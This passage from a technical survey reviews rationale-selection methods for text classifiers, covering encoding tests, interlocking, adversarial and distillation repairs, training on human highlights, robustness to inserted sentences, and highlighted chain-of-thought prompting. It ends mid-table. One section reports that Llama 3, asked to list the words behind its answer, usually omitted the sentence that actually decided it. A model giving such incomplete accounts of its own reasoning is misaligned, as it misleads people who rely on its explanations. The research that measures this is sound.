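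Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds of leakage. Let v be a set of positions in the text, xᵥ the words there, and Eᵥ an indicator that is 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions. A selector encodes if, for some selections that it really makes,

P(y | xᵥ, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ P(y | xᵥ)

In other words, the fact that the selector chose these words gives information about the label that the words alone don't.

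In one example, the input is three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. If a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is only 0.7, because there is an even chance that the label depends on b instead. But anyone who knows how the selector works can infer from the choice of a that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

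ROAR, the test that removes the selected features and retrains, fails to detect the encoding in this example. When c is 1, removing a leaves b and c, which contain no information about the label, so ROAR gives this selector its best possible score. EVAL-X does better, since Puli and colleagues proved that the selector with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But below that maximum, an encoding selector can score higher than one that doesn't encode. If the score is the average log probability given to the correct label, the selector in the example gets −0.44, while one that always shows a gets −0.61 and one that always shows c gets −0.69.

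Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the information that the selection adds, and call the resulting score STRIPE-X. With their penalty weight of 20, the encoding selector's score falls to about −2.5 and the other two keep their scores. In practice, trained models estimate both the original score and the penalty, and errors in those estimates can distort the result.

With this test, they found that REAL-X can also encode when it may select only one item. They built images in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. In every image, REAL-X selected the relevant animal picture and omitted the colour. Training on random selections evidently prevents arbitrary codes, but a selector may still leave out a deciding feature when the length limit is tight.

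The same thing happens when a language model lists its own reasons. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and the movie with another, followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and every word it had used to choose that sentiment. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but not the second sentence, which determines the adjective that applies to the movie. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation should reach.

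### Correlated words

Even without a code, the standard objective can favour the wrong words. Training a selector and a predictor for accuracy amounts to maximising the mutual information between the rationale Z and the label Y,

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. Researchers call this the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI.

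Suppose half of all beer reviews praise the look, and remarks about colour match the look rating 90% of the time. Remarks about smell match it 80% of the time, only because the smell and look ratings are correlated. A remark about colour then provides 0.53 bits of information about the look rating, and a remark about smell provides 0.28 bits. The objective scores smell about half as high as colour, although smell isn't a reason for the look rating. If the remarks about colour are vague and match the rating only 70% of the time, they provide 0.12 bits, and the objective scores smell higher.

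In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed a similar effect with the palate rating. During the first six passes through the data, the selector chose text about smell in more than 20% of reviews. It also often chose the reviewer's overall verdict, which correlates with every aspect.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) looks for words whose relationship with the label is the same across several groups of data, which it calls environments. Suppose smell matches look in 90% of the reviews from one group but only 65% from another. Knowing which group a review comes from then helps a predictor interpret a remark about smell, but not a remark about colour if colour is equally reliable in both groups. The method compares a predictor that is told the group with one that isn't, and penalises the selector for the difference in their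 performance. The paper proves that the invariant words are the best choice for a new environment about which nothing is known, given enough data, a powerful enough predictor and successful training.

Yu and colleagues credit this paper with a test that plants misleading punctuation in the beer reviews, which they adapted for their own experiments. *Breaking Free from MMI* reproduces results from another paper in which BERT-based models selected 10% of each review. In those results, agreement with human highlights improved unevenly, with the F1 score rising from 25.2 to 36.7 for look but only from 32.0 to 33.2 for smell. The method also requires data that can be divided into suitable groups, and it will treat a correlation as invariant if it is equally strong in every group.

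### Interlocking

Joint training can also get stuck on a poor selection, a problem that Yu and colleagues call interlocking. Suppose a text has two sentences and the first contains the better evidence, but a poorly initialised selector always picks the second. The predictor then learns only from second sentences. If the selector tries the first sentence, the predictor does badly because it has never trained on such input, and training pushes the selector back to the second. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with losses such as these:

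| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Once the loss is 2, neither component can lower it by changing alone, although a loss of 1 is possible.

Gradual change doesn't help either. If π is the probability of picking sentence 1, the expected loss is π + 20(1 − π) with the first predictor and 10π + 2(1 − π) with the second. Even if training always switched to the better predictor, the loss would rise from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3 before falling to 1 at π = 1. Training takes steps that lower the loss, so it stays at 2. Yu and colleagues proved that the loss has this kind of shape in general. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in π, and the minimum of straight lines can only form a hump, with low points at the ends.

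Their repair, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, weighted by attention, while the first receives only the selected words. Sentence 1 reaches the second predictor even if its weight is small, so that predictor can learn from it and the selector can learn that it is useful. The selector learns only through the second predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, A2R discards the second predictor, so the final prediction depends only on the selected words.

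Yu and colleagues tested A2R by deliberately causing interlocking. The first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance, so it rarely contains the reason for a smell or palate rating. In one test, they first trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. In the other, they put a comma or a full stop before the first sentence so that the mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of reviews. The table compares A2R with their version of Lei and colleagues' model in the hardest cases and one easier one. It shows F1 agreement with human highlights and, in brackets, how often the model chose the first sentence.

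| Test | Original model | A2R |
|---|---|---|
| Smell, 20 passes on first sentences | 11.0 (80.5%) | 46.3 (41.5%) |
| Palate, 10 passes | 5.5 (63.9%) | 45.5 (27.5%) |
| Palate, 20 passes | 0.6 (100%) | 0.6 (97.0%) |
| Smell, punctuation matches 80% | 3.4 (99.9%) | 53.2 (29.8%) |
| Palate, punctuation matches 80% | 0.6 (100%) | 43.5 (29.6%) |

A2R fixed every case but one. A version that trained the selector purely by attention also failed in that case, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from. The problem was hard to detect from accuracy. In the last row, the original model was right 82.0% of the time with useless highlights, and A2R was right 83.6% of the time with much better ones.

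On unaltered beer reviews, A2R raised the F1 score from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It made almost no difference for look (72.8 and 72.9), which makes sense because Yu and colleagues saw no severe interlocking there. On film reviews, the F1 score rose from 24.1 to 34.9.

### Adversaries and shared networks

Other repairs add components that compete with the selector. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a third player, which predicts the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector is trained to make this player fail. If it passes on only a full stop, the real evidence stays in the unselected text, the third player succeeds, and the selector is penalized. The paper also has the selector predict the label and use that prediction when it chooses words, because it is hard to select the evidence for an outcome without first predicting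 the outcome. This prediction also makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words, which increases the need for the third player.

But the third player can't rule out every kind of encoding. It requires the remaining text to be uninformative, which is essentially ROAR's criterion, and the selector in the coin-flip example meets that requirement perfectly. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the method's F1 score on film reviews was 28.0, against 24.1 for the original model. On beer reviews it was slightly better for smell (66.7 against 65.9) but worse for palate (50.3 against 51.0) and look (68.2 against 72.8). Film reviews probably suit the method better because people marked several phrases in each, any of which could reveal the label if the selector left it out.

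*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains selectors to find support for any label, correct or not. For the label "positive", one selector picks evidence from positive reviews, another tries to find equally convincing evidence in negative ones, and a third component learns to tell the two selections apart. A full stop is a poor choice for the first selector because the second can find one in almost any negative review, whereas real praise is harder to match. The paper proves that this competition leads to meaningful rationales in a simplified case, and reports favourable results on sentiment data in both automatic and human evaluations.

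A simpler approach is to give the predictor less freedom to learn a code. In folded rationalization (FR), which Wei Liu and co-authors proposed in 2022, the selector and the predictor share the network that turns words into vectors. Because the selector uses this network to read entire texts, the network can't specialise in a few meaningless marks as easily. A later method from the same group, MGR (2023), trains several selectors with one predictor, so the predictor depends less on any one selector's early mistakes.

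In the 2025 tests by Liu and colleagues, FR's advantage over the original model in matching human highlights varied considerably. When both selected about 20% of the text, FR raised the F1 score from 72.1 to 80.2 for look and from 49.8 to 69.4 for smell, but lowered it from 58.8 to 51.7 for palate. At 10%, FR gained at most two points. These comparisons didn't involve a planted shortcut.

### False correlations from clean data

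*Invariant Rationalization* deals with misleading correlations that already exist in the data. Liu and colleagues argue that joint training can also create correlations that the data doesn't contain. Nearly every review contains both a full stop and a comma, so neither helps predict the label. But if the selector picks full stops mostly from positive reviews, a selected full stop does predict a positive review. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for doing it more. They say previous methods wrongly treated the selector's output as an unbiased sample of the data.

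To support this, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments classified about 95% of them correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, which suggests that the fragments contained little real sentiment.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The predictor didn't reach 95% accuracy on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training examples. The 58% may understate how much sentiment the fragments contain, because that predictor was trained on full reviews. The experiment does show that a predictor can fit meaningless selections almost perfectly, so high accuracy during training is no evidence of a good selector.

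Their repair, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. With two classes, y equal to 0 or 1, and a(x) as the attacker's mask, the training goals are

attacker: minimise CE(1 − y, p(a(x) ⊙ x))

predictor: minimise CE(y, p(s(x) ⊙ x)) + CE(½, p(a(x) ⊙ x))

where CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the prediction is close to the target. If the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker can find a full stop in a negative review and cause an error. The second part of the predictor's goal then requires a probability of one half for that selection, since a full stop shouldn't favour either class. The selector trains only on the first part, as before.

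A mixed review could cause trouble, because the attacker may find genuine praise in a negative review and the predictor would then learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. If P₁ is the share of positive reviews with a phrase that the selector can use, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker can find it, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

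1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

For praise that appears in every positive review and a fifth of negative ones, this value is 0.92. If the phrase is equally common in both, the value is 0.75, so the predictor still favors the correct label. A full stop that appears in every review would also get 0.75. The repair therefore rewards the selector more for choosing genuine praise, but still allows the code.

On the beer reviews, with about 10% of the text selected, A2I raised the original model's F1 score from 48.8 to 57.8 for look, 63.7 to 66.6 for smell, and 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. It also raised FR's score, for example from 50.8 to 57.7 for look. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on the labels, scored 60.2 for look, 59.8 for smell and 50.4 for palate, although its highlights could be any length.

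Liu and colleagues planted no shortcuts in these texts, but they did measure how often the attacker succeeded. It succeeded very often against the original model but only about half the time with A2I, which is close to chance. This is more direct evidence against encoding than agreement with human highlights is, although it covers only the kind of attack that the model trained against. Comparing selections with human highlights would expose a selector that passes on full stops, but not one that responds to "Iran" and passes on "disappointed", as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

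### Replacing mutual information

*Breaking Free from MMI*, by largely the same team, identifies another weakness of the standard objective. A selector that has found part of the right highlight gains little by adding the rest. Suppose two phrases about colour each match the look rating 90% of the time and err independently. Either one alone provides 0.53 bits of information about the rating, but adding the second provides only another 0.21. The paper analyses cases like this one, where the phrases give overlapping information, rather than cases like "not good".

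To see the effect in a trained model, the researchers took human highlights from the smell data and replaced some of the words with random ones from the same review. Accuracy improved quickly as the share of highlighted words rose to about 60%, and more slowly after that. In contrast, the length of the vector that the predictor computed from the words grew faster as the share approached 100%.

They therefore train the selector to maximise this length. If Enc(Z) is the vector that the predictor computes from the rationale just before it classifies, the selector minimises

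−log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The reasoning is that a trained network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and only weakly to unfamiliar ones, so words that produce a long vector are words the network can use. The predictor still learns from the labels. The paper calls the method N2R, for "norm to rationale".

The results also include a second test of A2I, with five random starting points instead of one and about 15% of the text selected instead of 10%. The table gives F1 scores for two of the beer ratings and two hotel ratings.

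| Data | Original, 10% | A2I, 10% | Original, 15% | A2I, 15% | N2R, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 48.8 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Beer, smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 |

A2I gained 3 to 14 points in the first test but less than 2 in the second. The longer highlights may explain some of the difference, but the large gains clearly depended on the first test's settings. N2R gained 1.8 to 6.2 points in the second test. Combining its objective with mutual information raised the scores further, to 75.2, 71.3, 49.5 and 40.4. Mutual information seems to help more at the start of training, when the selector has found little of the evidence, and vector length seems to help more towards the end.

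N2R's text experiments measure agreement with human highlights and don't include planted shortcuts. In the pure version, the selector's loss doesn't contain the label, so the selector gets no direct reward for encoding it. The combined version brings that reward back. Neither version prevents interlocking. If the predictor has already learned to rely on commas or remarks about smell, those will presumably produce long vectors too.

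*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) instead addresses the difficult start of training, a "chicken and egg" problem in which the selector needs a good predictor to learn what matters, while the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. The problem is worse for small networks. The method trains a small model to imitate a larger one, its teacher. The small model's loss includes the difference between the two models' probabilities of keeping or dropping each word, and a similar term compares their predicted classes. The small model also learns from the labels.

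In one example, a small model misclassified a film review because of a negative remark about a television adaptation, but classified it correctly after learning from the teacher's selections. The paper reports significantly better accuracy on film reviews and two image datasets. As the punctuation tests showed, though, better accuracy doesn't guarantee better highlights. A small model that copies a teacher's selections can also copy the teacher's shortcuts.

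## Whether selecting text makes classifiers more accurate

Researchers make three claims about classifiers that read only a rationale. The weakest is that such a classifier is almost as accurate as one that reads the full text. A stronger claim is that it is more accurate, because the selector has removed distracting text. The third is that it performs better on texts unlike its training data. A model can satisfy one claim and fail another. For example, it may lose accuracy on ordinary reviews but be less affected when someone inserts a misleading sentence.

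Removing words can't add information about the label. If a selector computes the rationale Z from the text X alone, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the mutual information with the label Y. This is true even if Z includes the positions of the selected words, so a selector that encodes its prediction is no exception. The best possible classifier for full texts is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible one for rationales, since it could run the selector itself and ignore everything else.

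Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, especially with little training data. Suppose there are ten training reviews, five positive and five negative, and 5,000 words that each appear in half of all reviews regardless of the label. The chance that a given word appears in all the positive reviews and none of the negative ones, or the reverse, is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. About ten of the 5,000 words will do so, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from a word that does predict the label, such as "gorgeous". A classifier that never saw those ten words would make fewer mistakes. With thirty reviews, such coincidences almost never happen.

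A selector trained on the same ten reviews can't recognise the coincidences either. Selection should therefore help most when information about which words matter comes from another source, such as a person or a larger model.

### How much accuracy a classifier loses

Jain and colleagues describe a full-text model's accuracy as an upper bound for models that read only a rationale. They tested FRESH and two jointly trained models on tasks that included three from ERASER, the collection of datasets with human highlights. The table gives F1 scores for highlights made of one connected passage, about as long as the average human highlight.

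| Data and share of text kept | Full text | FRESH, gradients | FRESH, attention | Joint, REINFORCE | Joint, HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | not tested |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

No method in the table scores higher than a classifier given the full text. The better version of FRESH scores one point lower on two tasks and five points lower on the third. Its classifier still gets about 220 words of the average film review, which is 728 words long, but about 35 words of a medical abstract on Evidence Inference.

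Joint training can do better than these figures suggest. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained the predictor on full texts before training it together with the selector, which seemed to reduce the risk of the selector keeping everything or nothing. Without human highlights, their BERT model scored 67.2% on MultiRC, 88.3% on FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) and 88.9% on e-SNLI, compared with 68.1%, 90.2% and 89.7% for an ordinary BERT classifier. The losses were 0.8 to 1.9 points, although the selector's highlights had no fixed length.

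Human highlights can reduce the loss further. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) reports closing the gap to full-text models on most ERASER tasks with less than a quarter of the human highlights. Its training loss is

−log p(y | h ⊙ x) + β · KL[P(h | x), P(h)]

where KL measures how far the selector's probabilities for this text are from a fixed prior P(h). If the prior keeps 20% of the text, the selector pays a penalty for departing from 20%, and it has to earn that back through better predictions.

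### Learning from a larger model's selections

On IMDB film reviews, some small models were more accurate with a tenth of the text than with all of it. They learned through REKD ("rationale extraction with knowledge distillation"), the method from *Learn from A Rationalist* in which a small select-then-predict model imitates a larger one. The reviews were at most 256 tokens long, so a highlight had at most about 26 tokens. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

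| Model | Full text | 10% of text, no teacher | 10% of text, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The teacher closed about 80% of the gap between BERT Small and BERT Base (2.5 of 3.1 points) and about 60% of the gap for BERT Mini (2.9 of 4.9). Both small models also beat their full-text versions, but those versions had no teacher, and small models often improve by imitating a larger one, whatever text they are given. The paper doesn't report the fairer comparison, with a small full-text model that also learned from BERT Base.

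Experiments on images help to separate the effect of imitating a teacher's selections from that of imitating its predictions. The models could use about 15% of each image. Without a teacher, the smallest one correctly classified 79.7% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set. It reached 93.0% by imitating only the teacher's selections but just 65.0% by imitating only its predictions, so the improvement came from learning where to look. With both it reached 93.6%, still below the 96.8% it achieved with whole images. None of the small models in these experiments matched its own whole-image accuracy, so the gain over full input occurred only on the film reviews.

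### New kinds of text

A selector might generalise well if it keeps words like "excellent", which mean the same everywhere, and drops the details of a particular product. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this by training select-then-predict models on one set of reviews and evaluating them on two others, for a total of twelve combinations. HardKuma's performance did not differ significantly from that of a full-text model of the same type in nine of the twelve. The same was true of FRESH in five, when it used gradient-scaled attention or DeepLift, a method that compares the network's internal values with those for a blank input.

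These results support the claim that selection lowers scores only slightly on new kinds of text, but not that it raises them. HardKuma's average score was higher than the full-text model's in only three of the twelve combinations, and FRESH with gradient-scaled attention did so in one. Each average comes from only five runs, so a difference of a few points could easily be statistically insignificant.

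The drops in score were large for models trained on Yelp reviews. HardKuma scored 73.3 on IMDB, compared with 84.5 for the full-text model. FRESH with gradient-scaled attention scored 59.3 on the short sentences of SST, compared with 86.8. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that HardKuma learned vocabulary specific to Yelp from its very large training set. The share of text HardKuma selects also depends on its training data. It kept 57% of an SST sentence when trained on SST but only 14% when trained on Yelp, which may be too little because SST sentences average 17 words.

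FRESH's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attribution method, and faithfulness scores are a poor guide to that choice. For a Yelp model on SST, random highlights again did as well as integrated gradients and gradient times input, with a sufficiency of 0.41. Across methods, sufficiency and comprehensiveness correlated significantly with FRESH's accuracy in only a few cases. For the Yelp model on SST, the correlation was −0.67, so methods with better faithfulness scores tended to produce worse classifiers.

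### Inserted distractions

If a selector leaves out a misleading sentence, the predictor can't be misled by it. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) by inserting a sentence that doesn't change the correct answer, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. They compared a full-text BERT model with two select-then-predict models. One used the information-bottleneck loss, and the other, SPECTRA, computes the best-scoring selection within a length limit instead of drawing random masks. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points, but sentences written to resemble the real evidence lowered them much more. The table shows scores before and after these last sentences were inserted, as F1 for SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and as accuracy for the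 other tasks.

| Task | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, look | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the select-then-predict models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less after the insertion. But these models often start with lower scores. On SQuAD, both still score below the full-text model after the insertion, and on MultiRC all three models score within a point of each other. Selection has a clear advantage on the altered text only for the beer reviews and, with the bottleneck model, for FEVER.

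On the hotel reviews, selection made the results much worse. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the bottleneck model's selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. The predictor then received "dirty" with only a few other words, so "dirty" probably had more influence than it would have in a full review. With the beer reviews and an inserted sentence about tea, the selector picked the adjective only 20.5% of the time.

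The sentence's position also mattered. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

Selectors can learn to ignore distracting text. Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this raised the bottleneck model's accuracy from 82.6% to 87.0% on texts with added sentences that imitated the claims, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.2 points.

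Training the bottleneck model's selector on human highlights raised scores on ordinary texts but changed them little on texts with inserted sentences. On SQuAD, the score on ordinary texts rose from 77.1 to 86.5, while the score on altered texts stayed at 56.5. On FEVER and MultiRC, accuracy rose by 2.4 and 3.3 points on ordinary texts and changed by little more than a point on altered ones. Inserted sentences therefore caused larger drops, for example 30.0 points instead of 20.6 on SQuAD. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that human highlights don't help robustness, but the drops grew mostly because scores on ordinary texts were higher to begin with.

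### Training on human highlights

Human highlights contain information that the labels don't, so they are a more promising source of accuracy gains than a selector trained on labels alone. Carton and colleagues first checked how much a perfect selector could achieve by giving an ordinary BERT classifier only the words that people had highlighted. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER and from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI.

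After further training on highlighted text, BERT was almost always right on e-SNLI, but probably because of label leakage. The annotators followed different highlighting instructions for each label, so the words they chose to highlight can reveal the label.

Carton and colleagues then damaged the MultiRC highlights to see which errors matter. The highlights remained more useful than the full text until about 40% of their words were missing. Adding as many irrelevant words as a highlight already contained did much less harm. A selector that aims to match human highlights word for word treats both errors as equally bad, so they changed the training to penalise missing words more. They also tried selecting whole sentences, and marking words instead of removing them. In the last version the predictor receives

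xₜ + hₜ · u + (1 − hₜ) · v

for each word, where u and v are learned vectors that mean "important" and "unimportant". The predictor can still read an unimportant word, and training determines how much attention it pays to the mark.

The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the F1 agreement between the selected words and the human highlights.

| Data | BERT, full text | Selector trained on human highlights | Best variant |
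|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 (46.5) | 71.2 (57.1) |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 (68.4) | 91.5 (81.2) |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 (58.7) | 90.1 (59.6) |

The standard way of using human highlights lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best variant for each dataset was more accurate than full-text BERT, although the gain on e-SNLI wasn't statistically significant. All three of these variants mark words rather than remove them, so the gains don't come from reading only the rationale, and the highlight no longer guarantees which words the predictor used. Across all the variants tested, marking raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on MultiRC and 0.6 on FEVER but lowered it by 1.0 on e-SNLI.

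Another approach leaves the classifier's input alone and trains its attention to match human highlights. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did this for BERT on about 20,000 English social media posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. They chose one of BERT's attention heads and added a term to the training loss:

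classification loss + 10 × mean of (aₜ − hₜ)²

where aₜ is the weight the head gives to word t and h is the human mask. The weights add up to one, so this term is smallest when the highlighted words share the attention equally. It applies only to offensive and hateful posts that people had highlighted.

Classification performance barely changed. The F1 score was 0.682, compared with 0.674 for ordinary BERT, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.010 between runs. Agreement with human highlights rose from 0.130 to 0.539 on the measure that requires phrases to overlap by more than half. One faithfulness score, comprehensiveness, worsened from 0.447 to 0.417, while another, sufficiency, improved from 0.057 to −0.013.

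The better agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons more like a person, because the new loss term trains only a single head to reproduce human highlights and the rest of the network can classify posts much as before. Results on 7,000 Portuguese posts were similar, with an F1 score of 0.910 compared with 0.903 without the extra term, and a large increase in agreement with people. The effects on fairness were mixed. The English model became better at telling toxic posts that mention an identity group from normal posts that don't (from 0.757 to 0.835), but worse at telling toxic from normal posts when both mention such groups (from 0.762 to 0.714).

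In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign standard diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They had too few human highlights to train on, so they used highlights generated by a language model, Gemini 2 Flash. They tested plausibility on 150 summaries that medical professionals had highlighted.

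Their first method, which trains a classifier's attention on Gemini's highlights, made little difference. The F1 score averaged over codes went from 68.18 to 67.93, and agreement with the professionals on individual words rose from 9.5 to 10.6. The second method drops the document classifier and trains a model to label each relevant phrase with its code. Compared with an ordinary classifier tested on the same data, it raised word-level agreement from 8.1 to 21.8 but lowered the F1 score averaged over codes from 61.09 to 53.46. When every code assignment counted equally, the F1 score fell only from 68.18 to 67.75. Most of the loss must therefore be on rarer codes, which count as much as common ones in the average over codes but very little when every assignment counts equally.

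### Where gains appeared

Human highlights help more when labelled data is scarce. In Zaidan and colleagues' experiments, highlights eliminated about a third of a classifier's errors with 1,600 training reviews. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) added 96,679 highlights, as short extra training texts, to 87,252 labelled cancer reports. Accuracy at identifying where the cancer began rose from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of new labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. Highlights made explanations only slightly better. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal.

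Highlights are sufficient if the model can find the answer from them alone, but sufficiency doesn't reliably predict whether training on them will help. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, training on human highlights helped most on the dataset where BERT did best with only the highlights, relative to the full text. This suggested an inexpensive check to run before paying for annotation, but broader tests don't support it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the attention of four small transformers on human highlights for fourteen tasks. The results varied across tasks and models, and good sufficiency scores didn't predict where the training would help. Using sufficiency to filter out bad highlights gave inconsistent results for Metzner and colleagues, and a similar filter had no effect or a negative one for Carton and colleagues.

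Gains on new kinds of text are just as hard to predict. Kamp and colleagues found some gains for BERT, but these varied by task and model. *ER-Test* (2022) proposes testing such models on unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests, because earlier work had mostly tested them on data like their training data. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports that better agreement with human highlights didn't predict better accuracy on new kinds of text, and that this accuracy fell when training forced models to rely more on the highlighted words.

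## Marking key text in a language model's prompt

The most accurate classifiers in Carton and colleagues' experiments marked the important words and left the rest of the text in place. Prompt highlighting marks words in a language model's prompt in the same way to get a better answer. A bad highlight should do less damage here than in a select-then-predict model, because the language model still receives the unmarked words.

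Marking text in a prompt instructs the model but doesn't explain its answer. Running the prompt with and without the mark shows whether the mark had an effect, but finding out which words the model used still requires tests that delete or change words.

### Highlighted Chain of Thought

Language models often solve multi-step problems better when prompted to write out the steps first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. In Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT), Nguyen and colleagues have the model repeat the question with the key facts tagged, then tag those facts again in its steps, using the same number for the same fact.

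In one example, a family gets $0.50 for every 12 cans it recycles and has collected 144 cans. In the copied question, "every 12 cans" has tag 1, "$0.50" has tag 2 and "144 cans" has tag 5. The answer divides 144 (tag 5) by 12 (tag 1) and multiplies the result by $0.50 (tag 2). The result of the division has no tag because it isn't in the question.

The prompt contains eight solved examples in this format, then the new question and a short instruction. To produce the examples, the researchers tagged 15 problems by hand, marking a phrase if the question could not be answered without it. GPT-4o then tagged eight problems for each dataset, following the hand-tagged ones. The comparison prompt has the same eight problems and solutions, but no tags.

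The paper reports tests of HoT on 22 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, and the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. HoT raised accuracy over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by an average of 2.61 points in arithmetic, 2.58 in question answering and reading comprehension, 2.53 in logical reasoning, and 2.03 on hard tasks with long questions. The paper also reports a gain of 11.38 points on puzzles and on mathematics problems with added conditions.

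That figure contains an error. In the source table, one model's scores without tags are 65.00, 41.12 and 44.00, which average 50.04, but the table gives 40.50. This raises the model's gain from 9.04 points to 18.58. With the correct value, the average gain over the four models tested is about 9.0 points, which is also the mean of the table's average gains for the three tasks (8.13, 7.36 and 11.50).

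The nine-point gain is still far larger than the gains elsewhere. These tasks take a familiar problem and add a detail that makes the usual solution wrong. One puzzle has 12 coins, one of them rumoured to be heavier, but includes the detail that all the coins are identical. Without tags, the model began to explain how to find the heavier coin with a balance, while with tags it answered that no coin was heavier. Copying and marking the unusual detail probably makes it harder to overlook.

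However, the evidence for this larger gain is thin. The scores on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, are consistent with a test of only 34 questions, where a gain of 8.82 points would be three more correct answers. At least one of the other mathematics problems also contradicts itself by asking for four positive numbers and then setting three of them to zero. The expected answer ignores the requirement that the numbers be positive.

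Nguyen and colleagues also report that HoT reduces hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. They used SelfCheckGPT, which generates several answers to the same question and has a judge model check whether each sentence of one answer agrees with the others. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average score on five datasets fell from 21.22 to 14.92, where lower is better. But this score measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time does well. HoT made the answers more consistent. On puzzles about the order of seven objects, all five runs gave the same final answer for 62.4% of the questions, compared with 51.2% without tags.

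In a more direct check, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for specific errors in the answers. The average share of answers with at least one error fell from 28.5% to 24.2% across the same five datasets, though two of the datasets showed little or no change.

### How much the tags contribute

HoT makes the model repeat the question as well as tag it, and repetition alone can help. Nguyen and colleagues separated the two effects with four models and six datasets. Averaged over the models, the results were:

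| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
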